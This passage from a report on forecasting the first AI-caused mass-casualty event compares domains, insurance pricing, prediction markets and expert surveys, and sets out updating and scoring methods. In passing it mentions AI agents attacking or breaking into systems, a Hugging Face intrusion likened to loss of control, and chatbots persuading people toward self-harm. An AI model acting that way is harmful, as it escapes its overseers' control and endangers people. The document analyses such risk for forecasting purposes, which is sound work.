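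Shared failures matter most at the higher threshold. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a single fault kills at least 100 people through products in several domains. Such a fault would have a 40% chance of causing the first event of that size, twice the chance for either agents or aviation. Because it wouldn't belong to any single domain, the forecast should have a separate row for shared failures.

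The forecaster would also have to decide whether to count those deaths as one event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Doing so could make chatbots the first to reach 100 deaths, even though the harm would be the same.

#### Scores are not percentages

The rubric scores can't be converted directly into the share of failures that a regime's defences miss. Under that conversion, chatbots, which score 3 out of 16, would miss 13 of every 16 failures, and aviation, which scores 16, would miss none. Aviation's hazard rate would then be zero, but the 737 MAX crashes show that it is higher.

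A better approach is to assume that each extra point divides the missed share by some factor, and to try several factors. With a factor of 1.2, the missed share for a chatbot would be about 2.5 times that for a medical device with 510(k) clearance and about 11 times that for an aircraft system. With a factor of 1.5, it would be about 8 times and 195 times as large. With a factor of 1, the grades have no effect. No study has measured the factor, so the forecaster should publish results for all three.

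Even this approach can't capture technical safeguards that no law requires, such as those that made OpenAI's agents far less likely to attack in tests. The forecaster should use a direct test of the defences where one exists, and use the rubric only for domains without one.

### How insurers estimate the same terms

Insurers face a similar problem whenever they price a new risk. Trout and colleagues set out a simplified formula for AI agents:

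premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss. In a made-up example, a company's agents perform 50 million tasks a year, one task in 10 million causes a loss, and the average loss is $200,000, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Good safeguards might multiply that by 0.8, a risky sector by 1.5 and the danger of many customers claiming at once by 1.2, bringing it to $1.44 million. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $1.6 million.

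Each term needs its own evidence. For severity, insurers can use past AI incidents and the cost of similar failures without AI, such as data breaches. They can also hire people to attack the system and see how much damage it could do. Insurers normally estimate probability from years of claims, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for those records to remain accurate. They propose testing the current system under realistic conditions and counting how often it fails. For exposure, insurers often rely on a company's size or revenue. Records of how much AI the company actually uses would be better, like those from a device in a van that tracks how far and how well someone drives.

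Insurers also charge less when defences are good. According to Trout and colleagues, differences in engineering safety have changed nuclear premiums by up to about 40%, and companies with excellent computer security can get up to 25% off cyber insurance. These price differences are far smaller than the differences between domains suggested by a factor of 1.5 per point. But they compare customers within one industry, and every licensed reactor already has strong defences, so they are better evidence about how two nuclear plants differ than about how a plant differs from a chatbot.

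The economics of accidents has long distinguished use from precaution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls them activity and care. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven, and care is how cautiously they drive each mile. Trout argues that insurers can do most to improve care where a catastrophe would hurt people other than the product's customers. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

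Insurance prices currently provide little information about the worst events. Insurers limit AI cover to tens of millions of dollars and exclude some failures that could hit many customers at once. They can therefore price ordinary losses accurately without knowing how likely a billion-dollar loss is.

### Published forecasts of an AI disaster

Several groups have published probabilities for events near the upper threshold. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has one question on whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and another with higher figures. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a prediction market, where people bet mostly play money on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people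 with excellent records in forecasting contests).

The last column converts each probability into a constant yearly rate from the date of the forecast, so that forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare.

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Implied events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% | 0.26 |
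| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Manifold, October 2025 | $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million | End of 2030 | 71% | 0.24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% | 0.04 |
| The same survey, superforecasters | The same event | End of 2050 | 70% | 0.05 |
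| The same survey, public | The same event | End of 2050 | 35% | 0.02 |

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts imply a disaster about every four years, while the surveyed experts' forecast implies one about every 25 years. Most of that gap may exist because a loss of $1 billion counts as a disaster on either site, while the survey requires $100 billion. A software failure can easily cost $1 billion without killing anyone. The survey's threshold for deaths is lower than the sites', so the experts must think that an event with 50 deaths is fairly rare.

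#### What would count

Differences in wording can matter as much as the numbers. Metaculus's question requires the AI to behave unexpectedly and excludes disasters that people caused by failing to monitor the system properly. The creator of Manifold's market said that an event in which people neglected to check the AI would be "a clear YES". If investigators concluded that AI misidentified the school in Minab and that nobody checked the target, Manifold's question might resolve Yes and Metaculus's No.

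The Manifold market excludes traditional software bugs and simple, narrow machine learning. It also excludes damage added up over several incidents, yet one of its examples of a qualifying event is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. The creator plans to cancel the bets for any borderline year, which makes the price harder to interpret, because it is roughly the chance of a clear Yes given that the creator doesn't cancel the bets.

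Other markets measure different things. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of such an incident causing more than $100 million in damage during the year. The Hugging Face intrusion two months later resembles the loss of control the question describes, but it would count only if it caused more than $100 million in damage. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73% in February, when only a handful of people had traded on it. It would resolve yes if an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation blamed AI for the deaths, so it partly measures how people assign blame.

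#### Which domains the experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked where a disaster would come from. The most common answers were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and then transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. The worked example has no separate row for infrastructure or military systems, and its agent row covers only some cyberattacks.

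Those omissions could change the ranking completely. The example's total of 0.0015 events a year is about 26 times lower than the rate implied by the experts' estimates, though their threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion. If the experts were right about the total and the missing domains accounted for the difference, aviation and agents would each have about a 1% chance of being first, down from 33%. A forecaster should add rows for infrastructure, military systems and deliberate attacks before trusting a ranking at the upper threshold.

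A second expert survey gives much higher numbers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave about a 16% chance of the event they were asked about by 2031.

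Differences in method explain part of the apparent conflict between the two results. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy, which is hard to verify. The survey's 24 risks overlap, so one event could belong to several of them. The MIT figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute used medians. The institute's survey is the better starting point for a forecast of deaths.

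Forecasters agree less about larger events. In 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave probabilities from 1% to 40% for a global AI calamity and combined them into a forecast of 9.7%.

#### AI forecasters

Surveys go out of date quickly, a problem AI may help with. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) introduced a dashboard where several advanced models estimate catastrophic risks in near real time.

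A forecaster could ask such a system to estimate each term in the hazard model every month. Its estimates would be most reliable for terms with past data, such as user numbers. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as an unsolved problem, and the causal claim depends on a conditional forecast of how many chatbot deaths there would be if a regulator had to approve each model. Forecasting elections and company results well is also weak evidence that a system can forecast disasters that have never happened.

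### Updating the forecast

New evidence usually bears on one term of the model more than the others, so the forecaster should change that term and recalculate.

| New evidence | What to change |
|---|---|
| A company reports more users or more agent tasks | Exposure |
| Tests show that a safeguard blocks more failures | Missed share |
| A new model replaces an old one | Failures per use and missed share, with less weight on deaths linked to the old model |
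| Agents break into another organisation but hurt nobody | Failures per use and missed share, and perhaps the chance of passing the threshold |
| A new safety law takes effect | The rubric score at once, but the missed share only when there is evidence that defences have improved |
| Investigators settle AI's role in a disputed case | The record of past harms |

Deaths themselves call for a different calculation. The forecaster can treat the original estimate as if it came from a certain number of past events and years, then add the new ones:

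new rate = (assumed past events + new events) ÷ (assumed past years + new years).

In the example, agents have an estimated 0.5 fatal events a year. If the forecaster treats that estimate as equivalent to having seen one fatal event in two years, a further year with none lowers the rate to 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, and a further year with one raises it to 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The forecaster should wait for late reports before counting a year as having no fatal events.

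For very rare events, how much a new event changes the forecast depends almost entirely on how much the forecaster trusts the original estimate. If aviation's invented rate of 0.0005 is treated as one event in 2,000 years of evidence, a crash with 100 deaths would only double it. If it is treated as a twentieth of an event in 100 years, the same crash would raise it about 20-fold, to roughly 0.01. The second treatment is more realistic, because nobody has 2,000 years of evidence about AI in aircraft. A year without such a crash would barely change the rate in either case.

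A forecast with a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without an event. In April 2025 traders on Manifold gave a 15% chance of a $1 billion or 100-death incident by the end of that year. By October the chance had fallen to 8%. At a constant rate of risk it should have fallen to about 5%, so traders may have come to think the danger was growing, or too few people may have been trading to keep the forecast accurate. The chance of such an incident by the end of 2030 was 71% in both months.

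### Scoring the forecast

Before the period begins, the forecaster should publish the domains, thresholds and dates, the sources used to decide each case, and the rules for combining deaths and assigning them to domains. Those rules should determine, for example, whether a death counts under chatbots or medicine if ChatGPT persuaded the person to stop taking a prescribed drug. The forecaster should score disputed cases twice, once including every alleged AI contribution and once including only those confirmed by an investigator or court.

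The Brier score is a common way to measure a forecast's accuracy. The forecaster subtracts the outcome (1 if the domain came first, 0 if it didn't) from each domain's predicted probability, squares the differences and adds them up. A lower score is better. The invented forecast would score 0.25 if the next death came from a chatbot and 0.86 if it came from driver automation. Giving all five domains a 20% chance would score 0.80 whichever came first.

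One death is too little evidence to judge a forecast, so the forecaster should score the next 50 or so forecasts. The scores also need a fair comparison, because it is easy to look accurate when predicting rare events. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about an attack before 2025. Forecasters gave it almost no chance, and the question resolved No. Their score was nearly perfect, but anyone who gives every unusual disaster a 1% chance will score well most of the time.

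The best test of the claim about weak defences is to compare this forecast with a second one that uses the same exposure and past harms but sets the factor per rubric point to 1, so that the grades have no effect. If the forecast with the grades doesn't score better over many deaths, the grades add nothing useful. The grades could fail this test even if the claim is true, because the past harms in both forecasts already reflect the strength of each domain's defences. The comparison is therefore most informative for new products and for domains whose rules have recently changed.

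An event that kills at least 100 people may not happen for years, which would leave the forecaster with nothing to score. The forecaster can instead predict how many events will kill at least 3, 10 and 30 people in each domain, and check those predictions every year. Accurate predictions at 10 deaths would make the estimate for 100 more believable in domains where large accidents are bigger versions of small ones, such as road crashes. They would be less reassuring for agents, whose first mass-casualty event might have nothing in common with smaller failures such as deleting a user's inbox.
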